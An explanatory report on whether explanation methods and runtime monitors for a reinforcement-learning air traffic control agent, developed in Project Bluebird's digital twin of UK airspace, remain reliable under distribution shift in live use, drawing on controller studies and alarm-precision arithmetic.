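# Whether explanation and monitoring tools validated in simulation stay reliable in live use

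## The question and the concepts it needs

Explanation methods and monitors are tools that help people decide whether to trust the output of an AI system. An explanation method gives the reasons for a model's output, for example by scoring how much each input contributed. A monitor checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when people should not trust its output. One common type, the out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike those in the training data.

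Developers usually test explanation and monitoring tools in a simulator or on recorded data. Data in live use is different, and researchers call this difference distribution shift. It can degrade a model, along with the tools people rely on to notice that the model has become worse.

The Alan Turing Institute's case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* concerns an agent that learned by trial and error in a simulator of UK airspace. The agent so far exists only in simulation research, but the case study describes a hypothetical live trial in which it recommends clearances (instructions to a pilot, such as a new heading or altitude) to a human air traffic controller, who may accept, change or reject them. The institute asks whether "explainability methods and monitoring mechanisms validated in simulation" remain reliable in live operation, where traffic patterns,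 data quality and controller behaviour may all differ from training.

Whether the tools stay reliable in live use is a separate question from whether the agent performs well. An agent may cope with unfamiliar traffic while its monitor does not, or the reverse. "Reliable" also means something different for an explanation than for an alarm.

### What a reliable explanation does

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a user reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. A controller needs faithfulness and utility. A plausible but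 unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it may persuade the controller to accept a bad clearance.

An explanation tool can be useful without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a tool highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Good user performance therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and neither can users' opinions of the explanations. A chance correlation like this could also hold throughout a simulator study and then disappear in live use, because nothing ties it to the model's computation.

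Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation method is faithful everywhere. An explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space. On this view, a faithfulness score from simulated traffic applies only to simulated traffic until someone shows that it also holds for live traffic. The reliability of existing faithfulness metrics is also unsettled, and part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing it.

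To be useful, a tool must help the controller accept right recommendations and override wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A rise in accuracy alone does not show that it does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed. Participants who saw the two agree still followed the advice more often, and those who saw them disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations raised accuracy, but they too did so by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

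Users whose own judgement is less than 75% accurate make better decisions if they follow a 75% accurate adviser more often. The gain shrinks as the adviser's accuracy falls, and it becomes a loss once the adviser is less accurate than the user. So an explanation that "improved decisions" in a simulator may have done so only by leading users to follow a model that performed well there, and distribution shift can make that model less accurate in live use.

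*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments across a wider range of tasks and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies according to whether participants received feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after each case. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever partner did better alone, using a standardised difference, *g*, which is negative when the pair did worse. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31. With both, it was 0.3, though the interval around that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

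None of the underlying experiments deliberately varied feedback, so this is a correlation. If the relationship is causal, it is a problem for air traffic control, where feedback is incomplete because nobody finds out what a rejected clearance would have done after an override.

### What a reliable monitor does

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the risk that a monitor flags a safe case from the risk that it misses an unsafe one. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real hazards that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that do. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A more sensitive threshold raises both *d* and *f*, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Calibration includes using reference data to choose the threshold, which works only to the extent that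 the reference data match the data in use.

Alarms also have to come early enough to act on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitors for simulated robot arms, gives the example of a loose grasp that drops a block where the arm can hardly reach it. An alarm after the drop correctly predicts failure, but leaves little chance of rescuing the attempt. The equivalent for an air traffic controller is a conflict alert that leaves no time to turn either aircraft.

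It also matters what the monitor measures. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) point out that distribution shift does not always lead to failure, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar input will interrupt a system that is working well. In hospitals, over-cautious monitors of this kind have caused alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms, and have put patients at risk. Lin and Lee would rather monitor the safety property directly. In air traffic control, that would be the predicted distance between aircraft rather than how unfamiliar the traffic looks. They add that such a monitor must itself keep working under distribution shift.

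### Four kinds of shift

Let *x* be what the agent observes, such as positions, headings and flight plans, and let *y* be the outcome, here whether two aircraft will come too close unless someone acts.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls it covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs *x* changes but their relation to the outcome, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, a line of thunderstorms might force aircraft to take detours, so that the agent encounters headings and spacings that were rare in the simulator. The geometry that determines whether two tracks converge does not change. An out-of-distribution detector is most likely to work on this kind of shift, because the inputs look different from the simulated ones.

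The frequency of hazards can change between simulation and live use. Training exercises may include many conflicts per hour so that there is something to learn from, whereas a quiet live sector produces few. Each conflict still looks the same, so P(*x* | *y*) stays constant while P(*y*) falls. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this prior probability shift.

The relation between input and outcome can also change, which the same paper calls concept shift. Suppose the flight plan on file has an aircraft levelling off below other traffic, but the pilot has since received a clearance to climb through it. The agent's input resembles thousands from training that were safe, but this time there is a conflict. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* rates this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from data, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in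 what the inputs imply. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs will also miss the change, because the inputs look normal.

The last kind comes from people reacting to the tool. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, formally described predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a traffic forecast can send enough drivers to the road it favours to jam it. Conflict alerts are meant to change the outcome. The controller sees the alert and turns an aircraft early, so the predicted conflict never happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions self-negating. In the records of a live trial, a conflict that the controller averted can look the same as a false alarm, which makes *f* difficult to measure once people act on the alarms.

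There may be slower effects. The Turing Institute's case study warns that good automation tends to turn active controllers into passive observers. A controller who waits for a recommendation will produce different traffic from one who plans ahead.

Let θ stand for the parameters of the deployed model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once it is in use. A test on existing data estimates Risk(θ, D_init), the average error on the initial distribution, whereas the average error in live use is Risk(θ, D(θ)). Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that a developer who knows D(·) well enough to simulate it can work out the reaction before deploying the model. For air traffic control, that would require simulated controllers who respond to the tool as real ones do. This kind of shift overlaps with the others because it is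 defined by its cause: people's reactions may change the inputs, the frequency of hazards or the relation between the two.

### How often an alarm is right

A controller who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That is the alarm's precision, and it depends on *d*, on *f* and on the hazard frequency *p*, the share of all situations that are hazardous:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

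The numerator is the share of situations that are hazardous and raise an alarm. The denominator also includes harmless situations that raise an alarm. As an example, we can count the outcomes over 100,000 situations for a monitor with *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01.

| Conditions | Hazards | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01, *f* = 0.01 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | about 48% |
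| *p* = 0.001, *f* = 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 999 | about 8% |
| *p* = 0.01, *f* = 0.05 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |

The monitor is the same in the first two rows, but hazards are ten times rarer in the second, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 48% to about 8%. Getting back to 48% would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. A simulator test with many conflicts can therefore measure *d* and *f* correctly and still greatly overstate how often an alarm will be correct in live use.

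In the third row, the hazard frequency is back at 1% and the false-alarm rate has risen, as it might if storm detours pushed harmless traffic over the threshold. Changes of that size are realistic. Working entirely in simulation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out data over three runs.

The tolerable false-alarm rate also depends on *p*. In the same study's model, an alarm makes the robot stop and restart its task, and the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor is still worth using is roughly proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*). With failures in 11% to 14% of attempts, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%. The dependence on *p* carries over to aviation, but those percentages do not.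 A missed failure in the simulation only delayed the robot, while a missed conflict can kill people, which justifies many more false alarms per hazard.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

If the agent recommends a turn that would bring two aircraft together and the monitor raises an alarm in time, the agent has failed but the monitor has worked. The monitor can also fail while the agent handles the traffic well, for example by flagging every aircraft that has left its planned route. This wastes the controller's attention and makes later alarms less credible, but no dangerous advice has gone out. The worst case is a single fault that both makes the recommendation wrong and stops the monitor from raising an alarm.

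*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists ways monitors can fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Stale information is the most likely of these to affect the model at the same time as the monitor. The Turing Institute's case study describes how a radar gap or an outdated flight plan could make the agent's recommendations unreliable with no obvious sign to the agent or the controller. One monitor under consideration tracks the agent's value estimate, a running prediction of how well things will go, and treats a sudden drop as a warning. But the value estimate comes from the same data as the recommendation. If the data give the wrong position for an aircraft, the estimate will be based on the wrong traffic and may stay high and give no warning.

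Suppose the agent makes a dangerous error in one situation out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors in simulation. One error then goes uncaught in every 10,000 situations. Now suppose the agent makes errors at the same rate in live use, but one in five comes from stale data that also prevents the monitor from detecting it. The monitor still catches 90% of the other errors, but that is only 72% of the total, so nearly three errors go uncaught in every 10,000 situations. The agent in the case study learned from clean, complete simulated data, and a detection rate measured on such data doesn't account for these failures.

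## An air traffic control agent trained in a simulator of UK airspace

The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* comes from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace. The partners want to know how much of a controller's work an AI agent could do. An agent cannot practise on real flights, so they built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. They have used it to develop several agents, some of which follow rules or search for the best plan. The agent in the case study learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward.

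### The digital twin

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin combines recorded and simulated traffic. The twin draws on radar tracks, flight plans and clearances from more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, each a block of airspace normally under one controller. Outside those sectors, the twin replays real flights as they happened. Inside them, it has to predict how each aircraft will move, because the agent may send the aircraft somewhere the real flight never went.

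The usual tool for this is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a performance model that the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol maintains. BADA produces a single climb or descent profile for each aircraft type, but aircraft of the same type differ in weight, and airlines and pilots fly them differently. The Bluebird team therefore used recorded flights to learn how speed, thrust and drag vary around BADA's values. The twin draws a random correction for each simulated aircraft, so an agent can train on a realistic spread of climbs and descents.

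Pepper and colleagues tested the predictor's accuracy by comparing its average path with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, the predicted airspeed was off by 17 knots on average, compared with 23 knots for BADA. The predicted rate of descent was off by 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. Descent is the hardest phase to model, so errors in level flight may be smaller.

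### The agent

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained the agent on much simpler scenarios than the twin can simulate. Each scenario had one or two Boeing 757-300s in an artificial sector with crossing routes. While learning to keep two aircraft apart, the agent could only turn them, and both flew at 30,000 feet. A separate policy learned to make a single aircraft climb and descend.

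The policy for two aircraft receives ten numbers every six seconds of simulated time. For each aircraft, four numbers give the turn needed to head for the next waypoint on its route, the turn needed for the waypoint after that, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance between the aircraft and the direction from one to the other.

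The team left speed and wind out of the agent's inputs, keeping only the variables it considered essential because smaller inputs make training faster. Speed would have added little information in the simulator, where all the aircraft were the same type and flew at the same altitude, but it varies between aircraft in a live sector.

The policy has five possible actions: turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. A controller would not issue seven 10-degree turns in a row, so the software queries the policy repeatedly before time moves on and combines identical turns into a single clearance, such as "turn right 70 degrees".

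The reward consists mostly of penalties. Two of them matter most here, with all distances in nautical miles:

$$r_{\text{route}} = e^{-(c/6)^2} - 1 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{safety}} = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(m/5)^2}$$

In the route penalty, *c* is the aircraft's distance from the centre of its route. In the safety penalty, *d* is the current distance between the two aircraft and *m* is the forecast distance between them at their closest point. The safety penalty counts double, and it grows as *m* falls towards and below the legal minimum of 5 nautical miles. A third penalty, with a weight of 0.3, discourages instructions less than a minute apart. At the end of each episode, the agent receives a bonus if the aircraft left the sector correctly, stayed inside it until then and needed few instructions.

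A small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,200 parameters, turns the ten inputs into an action. It trained for 2 million steps on navigation alone and then for 30 million more with the safety penalty. In 100 test episodes in the same artificial sector, the aircraft came within 5 nautical miles of each other once. The policy issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour episode, or one every 22 seconds for just two aircraft, which is far more than a controller would want to read out over the radio.

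This agent could not take part in the live trial that the case study describes, because its input can represent only two aircraft. The trial would need a successor that handles a whole sector. The case study assumes that such an agent has already passed an exam adapted from the one for trainee controllers, but the exam trials that Pepper and colleagues report tested two other Bluebird agents. The case study also assumes that the policy stays frozen during the trial, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to audit but prevents the agent from adapting when live traffic differs from simulated traffic.

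### Whether a live trial has taken place

The supervised trial in the case study is hypothetical, but Project Bluebird has planned a real shadow trial for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Live data would flow from the control centre to the twin, with no connection in the other direction. An agent would instruct the digital copies of the aircraft while controllers directed the real ones, and the researchers would compare the two. At the time of the article, the researchers had not decided which agent to use.

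The project has made some of the preparations for the trial, and now has access to a live data stream, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the trial has happened. NATS's *Project Bluebird* web page does not report one, and neither does a March 2026 NATS post about two awards for the project. Without live results, the best available evidence on the monitors is how they work and what the twin leaves out.

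### What the proposed monitors measure

The value estimate that the case study proposes to monitor is a prediction of future reward from the current situation *s*:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *r_t* is the reward *t* steps from now. The discount factor γ, which Carvell and colleagues set to 0.99, gives later rewards less weight. Each step is six seconds, so a penalty ten minutes ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value.

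A second neural network computes the estimate. During training, it predicted the reward from each situation, and the algorithm corrected it according to the reward that the agent went on to earn in the simulator. If P_sim stands for the way traffic develops in the simulator and P_live for the way it develops in reality, the network learned

$$V_{\text{sim}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{sim}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{rather than} \quad V_{\text{live}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{live}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

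Given live traffic, the value network still predicts the reward that would follow in the simulator. It can share the policy's mistakes because both learned from the same simulated episodes. If a turn that is dangerous in reality always worked in the simulator, the policy will recommend it and the value estimate will stay high.

The value estimate can also fall when nothing is wrong. An aircraft flying 6 nautical miles off its route to avoid a storm, with no other traffic nearby, receives a route penalty of −0.63 per step. Two aircraft that are 30 nautical miles apart and on course to pass at exactly the 5-mile minimum receive a safety penalty of −0.59, after doubling. Because the value estimate adds up all the penalties, it may fall about as much for the harmless detour as for the close pass. According to the case study, a low estimate does not mean the agent will fail, and the link between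 the estimate and real safety margins needs testing.

Engineers could test the value estimate by comparing the predicted reward with the reward that live traffic produced. A persistent shortfall would show that the simulator was easier than live traffic. This test works only in hindsight, and only when the controller follows the agent's advice, because the estimate assumes that the policy will choose every later action.

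Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. If the policy gives one action 96% and the other four 1% each, *H* is about 0.22. If all five are equally likely, *H* reaches its maximum of about 1.61. High entropy might tell the controller that the agent has no clear preference. But that can be harmless: a policy split evenly between passing an oncoming aircraft on the left and on the right has an entropy of 0.69, even if both turns are safe. Low entropy is no guarantee either, because a policy that learned the wrong action thoroughly will choose it with near certainty.

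The case study also suggests an out-of-distribution detector, the only proposed monitor designed to detect distribution shift. The suggested technique was built for classifiers, so it would need adapting to a policy network.

If these signals use only the agent's own inputs, none of them can distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one that produces the same ten numbers. A detector could avoid this by including data the agent does not use, such as measured speeds, but its designers would have to know which extra data mattered.

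### Where live traffic differs from the twin

Keane and colleagues examine each component of the twin and record what it simplifies or omits. The case study adds faults that can occur in live data, and the table combines the two. Its last column is inferred from how the monitors work, not from test results, and assumes that the monitors use the agent's published inputs.

| Gap or fault | Possible effect in live use | Would the proposed monitors notice? |
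|---|---|---|
| The twin advances in 6-second radar steps | An aircraft at 450 knots covers 0.75 nautical miles per step, so a turn can start that far from its predicted place | No. Live inputs in 6-second steps look normal |
| The trajectory predictor learned from flights in July to September 2019 | Speeds and climb rates may differ in other seasons or years | No. Neither is an input |
| The twin has no holding patterns | An aircraft flies loops while it waits, which never happened in training | Probably the detector. The value estimate may also fall as the aircraft leaves its route |
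| It has no conditional clearances, such as a speed that applies from 12 miles before a waypoint | The aircraft changes speed when the twin does not expect it | No |
| It treats "speed greater than" as "speed equals" | The aircraft flies faster than predicted | No |
| It simplifies the terminal airspace around London's airports | Aircraft enter the sector at unexpected times or altitudes | The detector, if the resulting positions are unusual enough |
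| Live use relies on forecast winds, while historical simulations can use winds reconstructed afterwards from observations | Speed over the ground differs from the prediction | No. Wind is not an input |
| Radar gap | The agent works from an old position or a missing one | The detector may flag a missing value. An old position looks normal |
| Outdated flight plan | The agent guides the aircraft towards the wrong waypoint | Not while the old route looks plausible. The value estimate may fall once the aircraft turns away from it |

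The monitors work best when an aircraft is somewhere unusual, and badly when it looks ordinary but is about to move differently from a simulated one. Most of the documented gaps are of the second kind.

Some of these gaps are hard to detect even in the project's own tests. Pepper and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy on a week of traffic beginning 1 July 2019, which falls in the same three months as the training data. The measured error of 17 knots is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the predictor would be in January, or several years later.

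The twin could help prepare agents for wind in live use. It can give an agent a forecast while moving the aircraft with a different, hidden wind, so that the agent has to cope with forecast errors during training. The published agent did not benefit from this because it receives no wind information.

Recorded data can also hide a problem that returns in live use. NATS's systems sometimes log the clearance "descend when ready" as "descend now". Keane and colleagues correct this in historical data by checking on radar how long the pilot waited before descending. A live system cannot make this correction when the clearance is issued, because the wait has not happened yet. For the first few minutes, it may predict an immediate descent while the aircraft stays level, even though every input looks valid.

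### An aircraft flying 20 knots too fast

Suppose two aircraft follow the same route at the same altitude, 8 nautical miles apart. The simulator assumes both fly at 450 knots, so it predicts the gap will stay at 8 miles. In fact, the aircraft behind is flying at 470 knots. Ten minutes later, it is 20 × 10/60 = 3.3 nautical miles ahead of its predicted position, and the gap has shrunk to 4.7 miles, which is below the 5-mile minimum.

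An error of 20 knots is only slightly more than the predictor's average error for descending 737-800s. The agent's inputs look normal at the start because both aircraft are on their routes, and in simulation two aircraft 8 miles apart at equal speeds are safe.

The missing 20 knots changes the safety penalty in the reward function. The function calculates *m*, the smallest future distance, over the next 150 nautical miles of flight, or about 20 minutes. If the forecast assumes equal speeds, *m* is 8 miles and the doubled safety penalty is only −0.15 per step. At the real speeds, the gap would shrink by 6.7 miles over that period, so *m* would be 1.3 miles and the penalty −1.76. The value network learned from equal-speed episodes, and nothing in that training would lead it to give a low estimate.

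The estimate would probably fall as the aircraft drew closer, since the distance between them is an input. But the case study proposes treating a sudden drop as the warning, and the gap shrinks by only 0.03 miles per radar update. Policy entropy would stay low if the agent assigned a high probability to making no turn. An out-of-distribution detector would be unlikely to flag separations of 8, 7 or 6 miles if they were common in training.

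An explanation method could fail in the same way. The case study suggests contrastive explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the agent to recommend something else. If the agent recommended no turn, the explanation might be that the aircraft ahead was 8 miles away and that the agent would have recommended one at 5 miles. That could be entirely faithful to the policy and still leave out the speed difference, because the policy never received it. A controller who relied on the explanation could be reassured.

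Comparing the aircraft's actual position with its predicted one would reveal the error. Keane and colleagues test the trajectory predictor this way, both over a single radar update and over the time from one clearance to the next. Over one update, a 20-knot error puts the prediction off by about 60 metres, which is easy to overlook. After three minutes, the prediction is off by a nautical mile. A live monitor with a 1-mile threshold would raise an alarm then, six minutes before the aircraft lost separation.

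Such a monitor might also raise many false alarms. If the forecast of an aircraft's speed is wrong by 17 knots, the aircraft crosses the same threshold in three and a half minutes, whether or not traffic is nearby. If errors of that size are common in level flight too, it would be better to use the comparison to correct the forecast. Pepper and colleagues report that the project is working on this by using each aircraft's radar track to improve the prediction of its path. The learned model currently varies by aircraft type but does not adjust to how an individual flight is behaving.

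Another option is to allow for the error in advance. One of the twin's safety metrics widens the forecast paths by a margin for uncertainty and checks whether the aircraft would stay separated even if they received no further instructions. A check like this, run on live traffic with a margin of at least 20 knots, would flag the pair from the start. It measures the safety property directly, as Lin and Lee recommend, although a wider margin would again cause more false alarms.

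### The project's own checks

Keane and colleagues propose several checks for live data. The first is to define the operational domain and monitor whether live traffic stays inside it. Part of the definition is a list of explicit conditions, such as en route airspace above 19,500 feet and no military, police or emergency flights. For the rest of the definition, they suggest clustering the historical data and drawing a boundary around each cluster, so that software can quickly test whether a new situation falls inside one. When traffic leaves the domain, the twin would warn the agent not to trust its predictions, and a future agent could hand control back.

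This would help with aircraft that the twin was never meant to represent, but not with the aircraft flying 20 knots too fast, because 470 knots is an ordinary speed. The boundary describes which situations the twin has data for, and the twin's prediction for a flight well inside it can still be wrong.

A second check would measure how old the incoming data are and raise a warning when the delay passes a threshold. This is the most direct defence against a radar gap, which the value estimate and policy entropy can miss. Age is less useful for checking a flight plan, because controllers and pilots may follow a plan for hours without changing it. Comparing the plan with the latest clearances and the aircraft's track would be more informative.

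The project team also plans to compare live data with historical data for the same period. The historical version has been cleaned more thoroughly, so a mismatch would point to a fault in the live data pipeline. But the comparison can't be made until the historical version exists, and Keane and colleagues describe the online validation of live data as a lagging indicator. The comparison may also miss errors in the original radar or flight plan systems, because both versions depend on them.

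These checks belong to an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The claim here is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The argument's four parts cover the data pipeline, the virtual airspace, the trajectory predictor and the connection to AI agents. Each part depends on the one before it, so an error in the data pipeline can undermine the evidence for the other three.

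The assurance case covers using the twin to train and test agents, and leaves out safety in live operation. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin even for those uses. They present the case as an outline of the evidence the project still has to produce.

Some of that evidence has no agreed standard to meet. One test compares how long simulated and real 737-800s take to finish their descent. Where the two distributions differ most, the share of aircraft that have finished differs by about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for this figure because a sensible one would depend on the type of aircraft and the amount of data. For now, they check whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones.

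They also leave open whether the twin can be assured separately from the agents that use it. They assume so in their assurance case, but note that an agent and the twin may together behave in ways that tests of each would not reveal. This is more likely with a reinforcement learning agent, because training reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator. The agent may come to depend on a simplification that made little difference to the twin's average accuracy, such as having aircraft always fly at exactly the instructed speed.

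## Explanations shown to air traffic controllers in simulators

In the proposed live trial, the controller would be the last check on the agent's recommendations. Many of the twin's documented gaps would not trigger the proposed monitors, so the controller would have to spot some bad clearances without an alarm, perhaps with the help of an explanation. Research projects in the UK, France and Spain have shown controllers explanations of this kind, but only in simulators.

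### What controllers could diagnose

The UK study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), used two other agents from Project Bluebird, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote with help from expert controllers. Falcon searches for an efficient set of flight paths that keeps all the aircraft apart. The researchers asked controllers to think aloud as they watched each agent direct traffic in a simulated sector.

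The researchers talked to controllers before deciding what to display. For a selected aircraft, the screen highlighted the relevant aircraft, meaning the other traffic that limited where it could safely and efficiently go. A scrolling list showed the agent's recent clearances. For the Falcon agent, the screen also showed the planned paths. The Hawk agent plans no further than its next clearance, so controllers had to infer any longer plan from the list.

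The highlights helped controllers diagnose one of Hawk's mistakes. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged Hawk too cautious.

In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have sent back to its own route. The controllers called this overcontrolling but could not work out the reason from the screen.

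Falcon was harder to read because it plans for many aircraft together. It searches for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the traffic relevant to that path. It then adds the traffic relevant to those aircraft, and so on, before optimising all the paths jointly. An aircraft may therefore be turned because of another that is several steps along this chain. Controllers liked seeing complete plans, but one found the display "a lot to interpret".

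Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They compared its decisions with those of a competent controller and often judged that it fell short. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if the way it controls traffic does not meet their professional standards.

These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or any comparison with an ordinary radar display. The controllers only observed and did not have to accept or reject clearances, so the study cannot show whether the displays would have improved their decisions.

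The same displays would be harder to provide for the reinforcement learning agent in the case study. Falcon computes a plan before it issues a clearance, so the screen can show that plan. The published reinforcement learning policy turns the current situation directly into an action, with no plan or list of relevant aircraft to show. Its developers would need a separate method to produce them, and would have to test whether the result was faithful to the policy.

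### Whether the agents controlled safely

NATS teaches new controllers the fundamentals in a five-month course. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the course and its exam for AI agents and calls the result Machine Basic Training. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which skills to include. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises stay hidden until the test.

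The exam consists of three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches each one and grades the agent on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then reads the instructors' reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. To pass, the agent must be satisfactory in all four. The exam leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as how well a trainee copes after making a mistake.

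At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, to check whether the grades were consistent. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's *W*, a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

| Agent and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
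|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Hawk improved after its developers revised it in response to the first assessment, but it still failed on safety. Although it kept the aircraft at least the minimum distance apart, the assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure separation".

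Ensuring separation means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart without further instructions, even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. A controller who leaves two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart on the same route and relies on both flying at exactly the predicted speed has not ensured separation. Ensuring separation would protect against many differences between simulated and live traffic, but neither agent demonstrated this skill.

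Carvell and colleagues did not grade a reinforcement learning agent, although the case study's trial assumes that one has passed. They plan to test more agents once those agents are mature.

Passing the exam would still be limited evidence about live use. To check that the digital twin reproduced the exam accurately, the team compared its simulated flights with those in NATS's training simulator. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their counterparts. The agents therefore take much the same exam as human trainees, but the comparison did not test either simulator against live traffic. The exam also grades only the agent's control of traffic, so an agent could pass with misleading explanations or a monitor that never raised an alarm.

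### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), part of a European project called ARTIMATION, compared two ways of presenting an algorithm's solution to a conflict between aircraft. The plain display showed the recommended paths and the instructions the controller would need to give. The other added a heatmap of the alternatives the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed changes of path that would keep the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas showed changes that would bring them closer. A controller could use the heatmap to check whether a left turn would also work, or how long a turn could wait.

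The 21 participants were at ENAC, a French training school for controllers and pilots. Ten were students near the end of their training. The other 11, classed as experts, were seven instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training. Everyone used both displays, in varied order, while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity that the researchers used to estimate workload.

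Estimated workload was lower with the heatmap than with the plain display (*p* = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the tool (*p* = 0.048). They did not expect the heatmap to improve their work any more than the plain display would (*p* = 0.62), and a measure of acceptance from brain activity showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.07). With four outcomes, a common correction for multiple tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and none of these results meets that threshold. Cartocci and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

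The workload may have been lower because the heatmap made the recommendation easier to check, or because participants checked it less. The experiment did not measure the speed or accuracy of their decisions, so its results don't show which explanation is right. In Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, explanations led people to follow advice more often whether it was right or wrong, and the same could have happened here.

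A heatmap can also be wrong in live use because it depends on predicted flight paths. Its green areas allow a margin of 2 nautical miles above the 5-mile minimum. If two aircraft approach each other 20 knots faster than predicted, the error uses up that margin in six minutes, and the area stays green unless the system updates its prediction.

### Whether results from students carry over

Students were more willing than experts to use the ARTIMATION tool, whichever display they saw. Expertise accounted for about 25% of the variation in willingness, compared with 7% for the heatmap. Students also expected the tool to have a greater effect on their work. A study of students alone would probably overestimate how readily experienced controllers would accept such a tool.

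The heatmap's effects on workload and willingness did not differ significantly between students and experts, but a difference could easily go undetected with only 21 people. In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts favoured the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide important information.

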